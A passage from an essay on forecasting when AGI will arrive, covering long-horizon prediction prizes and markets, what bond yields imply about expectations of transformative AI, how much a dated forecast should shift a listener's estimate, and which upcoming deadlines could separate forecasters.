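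The organisation also has to last. If it has a 1% chance of closing each year for reasons unrelated to AI, it has about a 48% chance of surviving to the end of 2100 and less than a 1% chance of surviving to 2500. Honest reports would still be best, but the prize would give forecasters little incentive to make them.

Someone also has to judge whether a forecast came true. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet between Bryan Caplan and Karnofsky that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, in at least one year. The test is whether this is plausible "according to Bryan Caplan", so the bet depends on one of the bettors being alive and judging fairly 18 years from now.

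A market lets forecasters collect without waiting for the event. Someone who buys a contract on AGI by 2100 can sell it in 2036 to someone who plans to sell it in 2046. An organiser could also score forecasts directly against the 2036 price. If a forecaster expects that price to be *m* on average, with variance *v*, the expected Brier penalty for reporting *q* is

(q − m)² + v,

so the best report is *m*. A forecaster who believes 50%, and thinks that later traders will be right on average, should say 50%. If she expects them to be ten points too high, she should say 60%.

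This improves on asking two teams to predict each other today, because traders in 2036 will have ten more years of evidence. That evidence could be considerable for a contract on AGI by 2100. But for a contract about 2500, traders in 2036 may know little more than today's traders, and most would care only about what the next buyer will pay.

Tying up money for decades also discourages people from correcting a price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2100 costs 40 cents, and a trader is sure it's worth 50. If the correction takes until 2100, the trader's 25% gain amounts to 0.3% a year. If it takes ten years, the gain is 2.3% a year. Ten-year US government bonds were paying more than either on 2 December 2026, at 2.91% a year above inflation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). A market can remove most of this problem by investing traders'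 stakes until the contract settles.

A scoring rule can't remove the problem that money may be worthless by the payment date. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that if two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices reflects only the cases in which a payment would still be worth something. Dividing the price of an AGI contract by the price of a safe bond that pays on the same date therefore gives the report from the survival formula, with the value of a dollar replacing the chance of being alive. A contract that pays if humanity goes extinct should trade at zero even if every trader expects extinction, because the payment would be worthless.

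### Interest rates as an indirect bet

Ordinary bonds avoid some of these difficulties, because people who expect either great wealth or extinction have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI, they would save less or borrow more now, and interest rates would rise. The standard formula is

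r = ρ + g/σ,

where *r* is the interest rate above inflation, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption and σ is their willingness to move spending from one year to another. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define beneficial transformative AI, gives 31%. A risk of extinction has the same effect as greater impatience.

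Rates have never been near 31%. In their original post, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. Halperin took a similar view in March 2026, when the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he said this rate was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and far from what it would be if markets reflected the expectations about AI common in San Francisco.

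The figure of 31% is for a market that is certain of explosive growth throughout the life of the bond. A 30-year bond responds much less if the growth is uncertain or comes later. The same assumptions give the following rates if there is some chance that growth jumps to 30% a year, or that humanity dies out, in twenty years' time:

| Chance of the event in twenty years | 30-year rate, explosive growth | 30-year rate, extinction |
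|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 11.7% | no lending |

The interest rate rises slowly with the probability of explosive growth because a bond's value comes mostly from the cases where its owner will need the money. Even a 50% chance of explosive growth would add only about two percentage points to the rate. The 2026 bond market is therefore good evidence that investors are not certain of transformative AI by the 2040s, but much weaker evidence that they give it less than a 25% chance.

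The recent rise in long-term interest rates doesn't show that investors expect transformative AI, either. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that the US 30-year rate above inflation was around 3%, close to an 18-year high. Anyone who assumes that the rate would otherwise be 2% could infer that investors see a little over a one-in-four chance of transformative AI. But rates were about as high in 2008, when few investors can have been thinking about it. Robertson's sources mainly blamed heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Companies that borrow to build data centres must expect AI to be profitable, but not necessarily to produce growth of 30% a year.

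Economists also disagree about whether good news for AI should raise interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models from November 2022 to December 2025. Rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecast an earlier date for AGI.

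In a simple version of the standard theory, those falls would mean that investors came to expect slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Neither is an obvious response to faster progress in AI. Andrews and Farboodi describe other possible explanations, such as the gains from AI going to wealthy people who save much of their income, or those gains making US government debt safer. They say their data can't settle which is right. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory itself, arguing that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge some exceptions to the theory. For example, rates might not rise if AI kept inventing goods that people badly wanted to buy, since people would still have a reason to save.

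The economist Caleb Maresca has written papers that reach opposite conclusions about how AI could affect interest rates, Blockworks reports. In one, people who expect AI to replace most workers rush to invest in it, which drives rates up. In the other, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. A low rate could therefore mean that investors expect either little or a great deal from AI, depending on the model.

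Whichever model is right, an investor who disagrees with the market can profit once other investors come to agree, without living to see transformative AI. Someone who thought long-term interest rates were too low could bet against long-term bonds and gain when their prices fell, but could also lose everything before then. Chow and colleagues considered interest rates for terms of up to 50 years, so two investors who disagreed only about whether AI would arrive in 2100 or 2500 would have no reason to disagree about the price of any bond in that range.

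## How far should a dated forecast change one's own estimate?

Most people who hear a date for AGI can't check the reasoning behind it, so they have to treat it as testimony. The forecast's Bayes factor determines how far it should change their own estimate. This is how many times more likely they were to hear the forecast if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, then hears a researcher predict it by that year. The listener thinks the researcher had a 60% chance of making this prediction if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.5, and under Bayes' theorem the listener multiplies their odds by it. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, which become 0.375, a chance of about 27%. Suppose instead that the speaker heads an AI company and would have made the same prediction with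 90% probability either way. The ratio is then 1, so the listener should stay at 20%, however famous the speaker is.

A forecast from someone who often raises false alarms can't have a high likelihood ratio. If someone had an 80% chance of predicting AGI by 2035 even when it wasn't coming by then, the ratio couldn't exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, so the forecast could raise a listener's estimate from 20% to at most 24%. If the false-alarm rate were only 10%, the ratio could be as high as 10, which would raise the estimate from 20% to 71%.

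A listener should adopt a forecaster's probability if the forecaster is well calibrated and knows everything the listener knows and more. A good weather service generally meets these conditions, but nobody has shown that anyone who forecasts AGI does.

Cautious forecasts should also change the listener's estimate. If the researcher had said that AGI would not arrive by 2035, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the listener's estimate would have fallen to 14%. Good's *Weight of Evidence* describes Alan Turing's discovery that when a hypothesis is false, the ratio in its favor should average 1. If AGI isn't coming by 2035, the listener has a 40% chance of hearing a forecast with a ratio of 1.5 and a 60% chance of hearing one with a ratio of 0.67, so the average is 1. People who raise their estimate after every bold forecast and ignore the cautious ones fail this check.

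### A date that is always twenty years away

About a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. If forecasters say this whatever the evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a listener learns nothing about the date. If they say it 40% of the time when AI really is that far off and 33% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1.2, which would raise a 20% estimate for those years to 23%. Both ratios fit the collection, and nobody can tell which is right without knowing when AI arrives.

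A forecaster can keep a constant horizon without being careless or self-interested. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, will always have a median about twenty years away. That may be a reasonable opinion, but a listener who heard it in 2006 and hears it again in 2026 learns only that nothing in between changed the forecaster's mind.

A forecaster with a steady bias is more useful than one who says "twenty years" about everything, because a listener can correct only the first one's forecasts. Todd found that company leaders' six-month promises tended to come true in six to eighteen months. If a leader says "six months" for things a year away and "two years" for things four years away, a listener can double the figure.

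Changes of mind can also be informative, especially when they go against the forecaster's known leaning. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, described his guest, the AI researcher Ege Erdil, as expecting the full automation of remote work to take another 30 years. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The two forecasts may not cover quite the same work, but the wait fell from about 30 years to 14 in less than two years. An early date has a higher likelihood ratio when it comes from a doubter, who is much more likely to announce one after seeing strong evidence, than from an optimist, who might have announced one anyway.

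### Many voices and one report

In November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates earlier within days of each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, attributes this to METR's report on the speed of progress at Anthropic and names the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano as two prominent examples. Lifland and colleagues confirm that the report influenced their new dates more than any other source.

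Suppose the report justifies a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of superintelligence by 2030, and a listener who starts at 20% hears from five forecasters who raised their estimates because of it. If the listener treats the five as independent, the combined ratio is 2⁵, or 32, and the listener's estimate rises to 89%. If all five are only repeating the report, the ratio is still 2 and the estimate should rise to 33%. A listener who had already read the report and reached 33% should not raise the estimate again after hearing from them.

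The right answer is probably between these extremes, because experts who read the report also judge whether METR's methods were sound. If each of the five experts' judgments contributes a ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio is about 3.2, and the estimate rises to 45%.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes considered two people reporting on the same event. One person's report usually makes a similar report from the other more likely, since both may have seen what happened. But for someone who already knew what had happened, the first report might not make the second any more likely. This suggests a test for AI forecasts. If you knew for certain that AGI would arrive in 2045, and then heard one forecaster say 2030, would you expect an early date from the next forecaster too? If so, the two probably share a source or a habit of thought, and the second forecast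 should count for less.

Some of the November revisions may reflect no new information. Mowshowitz complains that many people were correcting their earlier failure to react to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Someone who took those statements seriously at the time has no reason to change their estimate when others revise theirs.

### Two meanings of "weight"

Good defines the *weight of evidence* as the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Turing used the factor for codebreaking at Bletchley Park in 1941, and the logarithm let him add up independent pieces of evidence. He measured it in *decibans*, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm. Good thought that one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive. The researcher's forecast, with a ratio of 1.5, provides 1.8 decibans, and the speaker who raises false alarms 80%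 of the time can provide at most one.

Some disagreements about small probabilities are large on this scale. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* points out that log odds, unlike percentages, don't compress differences near 0% and 100%. Moving from 0.01% to 1% takes about 20 decibans of evidence, as much as moving from 1% to 50%. A forecast with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would move someone from 0.01% to only 0.015%.

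Keynes used "weight" in a different sense, to mean the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. He writes in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes* that new evidence may raise or lower a probability "but it will always increase its 'weight'".

One of his examples is an urn of black and white balls. If half the balls are known to be white, the chance of drawing a white one is 50%. It is also 50% if nobody knows the proportions and neither colour is favoured, but that figure has less evidence behind it. After someone draws a white ball and puts it back, the chance that the next ball is white is still 50% for the urn with known proportions. For the other urn, it rises to 67% if every proportion was equally likely at the start.

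A forecast can also move two people by different amounts when both give AGI by 2035 a 20% chance. If one has studied the subject for years and the other has guessed, a forecast that moves the guesser a long way may hardly move the other. Bayes' theorem allows this because the likelihood ratio depends on what the listener already knows. If the forecast rests on a graph the listener has studied, their ratio is close to 1.

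In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was more confident in its forecast because Lifland and colleagues had better evidence for dates that had hardly changed, a gain in what Keynes called weight. More evidence usually makes an opinion harder to shift, but less than three months later METR's report shifted theirs a great deal.

Keynes wasn't sure that his idea had "much practical significance", and he could find no rule for when to stop collecting evidence and act. He returned to it in his later work on long-term expectations. As *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts, he wrote that it would be foolish to attach great weight to "very uncertain" matters, and explained that by this he did not mean very improbable ones.

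### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make a similar point about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves" and that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast owes them an explanation of where the number came from.

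They see three ways to justify such a number. A forecaster can count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but there are none for extinction caused by AI. A forecaster can also rely on a theory. Astronomers partly do this when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones and some physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, and judgments vary enormously. In the XPT, the median expert put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more.

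Scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate rare risks, which limits how well a good track record can show whom to believe. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001, so the first forecaster does worse by only about 0.0001, even if 1% exaggerated the risk a hundredfold. On an ordinary question that resolves "yes", saying 70% instead of 60% improves the Brier score by 0.07, enough to offset 700 such exaggerations. Under the logarithmic score, the same improvement offsets only about 15.

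Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster F who knows the true probability of every event, and a forecaster G who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They calculate that F would have a 95% chance of outscoring G only after each had made around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

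Those numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, 99% of their answers would be identical, and the scores on those answers would cancel out. By a rough calculation, F would then need about 140,000 questions under the logarithmic score and 100,000 under the Brier score. If every event had a true probability below 1%, 1,000 to 1,400 questions would be enough. Researchers could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating rare risks, though at some expense. But the objection still has force, because they could not find a thousand resolved questions that resemble human extinction.

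Another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less convincing. They suspect that unsure forecasters report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score severely penalizes a forecast that was far too low. If a forecaster thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million, the report with the best expected score is the average, about 1%. That is also the probability this person should assign to the event, so the scoring rule has not inflated the forecast.

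Defenders of forecasting reply that every policy implies some probability, even if nobody states it. If a restriction on AI costs 1 unit and would remove a risk of losing 1,000, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.1%. The median expert and the median superforecaster would both support it, although their estimates differ by a factor of eight. If the possible loss is 100, the threshold rises to 1%, and only one of them would support it. Unreliable estimates can therefore be useful when every plausible estimate leads to the same decision.

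Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that work across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their blog, then called AI Snake Oil, objected there that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk is high.

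To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much it would change the probability of disaster, so even a reliable estimate of that probability is not enough. Alexander explains that a conditional forecast may not show the policy's effect, because governments might restrict AI mainly when it already looked dangerous. Disasters could then be more common with restrictions than without them, even if the restrictions prevented some.

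The argument about rare events applies less to AGI dates, because many forecasters give them probabilities well above 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and think that skill in making them can carry over to later ones. They object to how the milestones are defined. For example, they agreed with Metaculus users who gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams, which they consider too weak a test to matter much for policy.

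A forecast that comes with its reasoning is more useful to a listener than a bare number. Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for experts who present their findings as a model, partly because simple formulas built from experts' own criteria often beat the experts. A model also helps a listener find the assumption on which experts disagree. For forecasts by non-experts, they suggest asking whether the argument would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

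A model can still be wrong, but other people can find and correct its mistakes, which they can't do with a hunch. For example, people found mistakes in the model behind *AI 2027*.

### What the next deadlines can teach

Future results should change how much a listener trusts each forecaster, but a "yes" often changes it by a different amount than a "no". In one extreme case, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and XPT experts gave this a 9% chance while superforecasters gave it 1%. A listener who starts out trusting the two groups equally should give the experts 90% of the weight if he does, but the superforecasters only 52% if he doesn't. It would take 26 independent "no" results on questions with the same forecasts to cancel one "yes".

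The groups can also calculate beforehand how much evidence to expect. On average, the result will favor the experts by half a deciban if their 9% is right, and the superforecasters by about a quarter of a deciban if their 1% is right. Both are below the smallest weight of evidence that Good thought people could perceive.

The disagreement between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil will be easier to learn from. Patel asked both how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives it about 20%, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

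Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, an even earlier deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a more precise definition to judge the forecast, and put the chance at around 6%. Anthropic gave no single probability, so the table below assumes 70%. It also uses exactly 50% for Kokotajlo.

| Event | Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Factor for the higher if it happens | Factor for the lower if it doesn't |
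|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by early 2027 | Anthropic, 70% (assumed) | Redwood Research, 6% | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| AIs better than any human expert before 2029 | Kokotajlo, 50% | Erdil, 20% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | XPT experts, 9% | XPT superforecasters, 1% | 9 | 1.09 |

These factors are valid only if both sides are forecasting the same event. Erdil's own words differed slightly from Patel's summary. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would improve itself enormously within three years without more computing power. With 10% instead of 20%, the factors in the middle row would be 5 and 1.8.

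The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are about still other events, including the superhuman AI researcher, which the Project thinks will probably arrive in 2027, and AI able to automate all white-collar work, which Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, which may include physical work. AI taking over AI research in 2027 would not prove Erdil wrong about 2040, because Erdil mainly doubts that automated research would speed up progress so much.

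Some public disagreements are too small for one deadline to settle. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If that means 40%, and the Project's "probably" means 60%, either result will favor one forecast over the other by a factor of only 1.5.

Most news about AI in 2027 will also do little to show whether early or late dates are more accurate, because people who forecast late dates may also expect rapid progress in the near term. Erdil, for example, expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If Erdil gives the laundry robots an 80% chance and Kokotajlo gives them 90%, their arrival would favor Kokotajlo by a factor of only about 1.1, while their failure to arrive would favor Erdil by a factor of 2.
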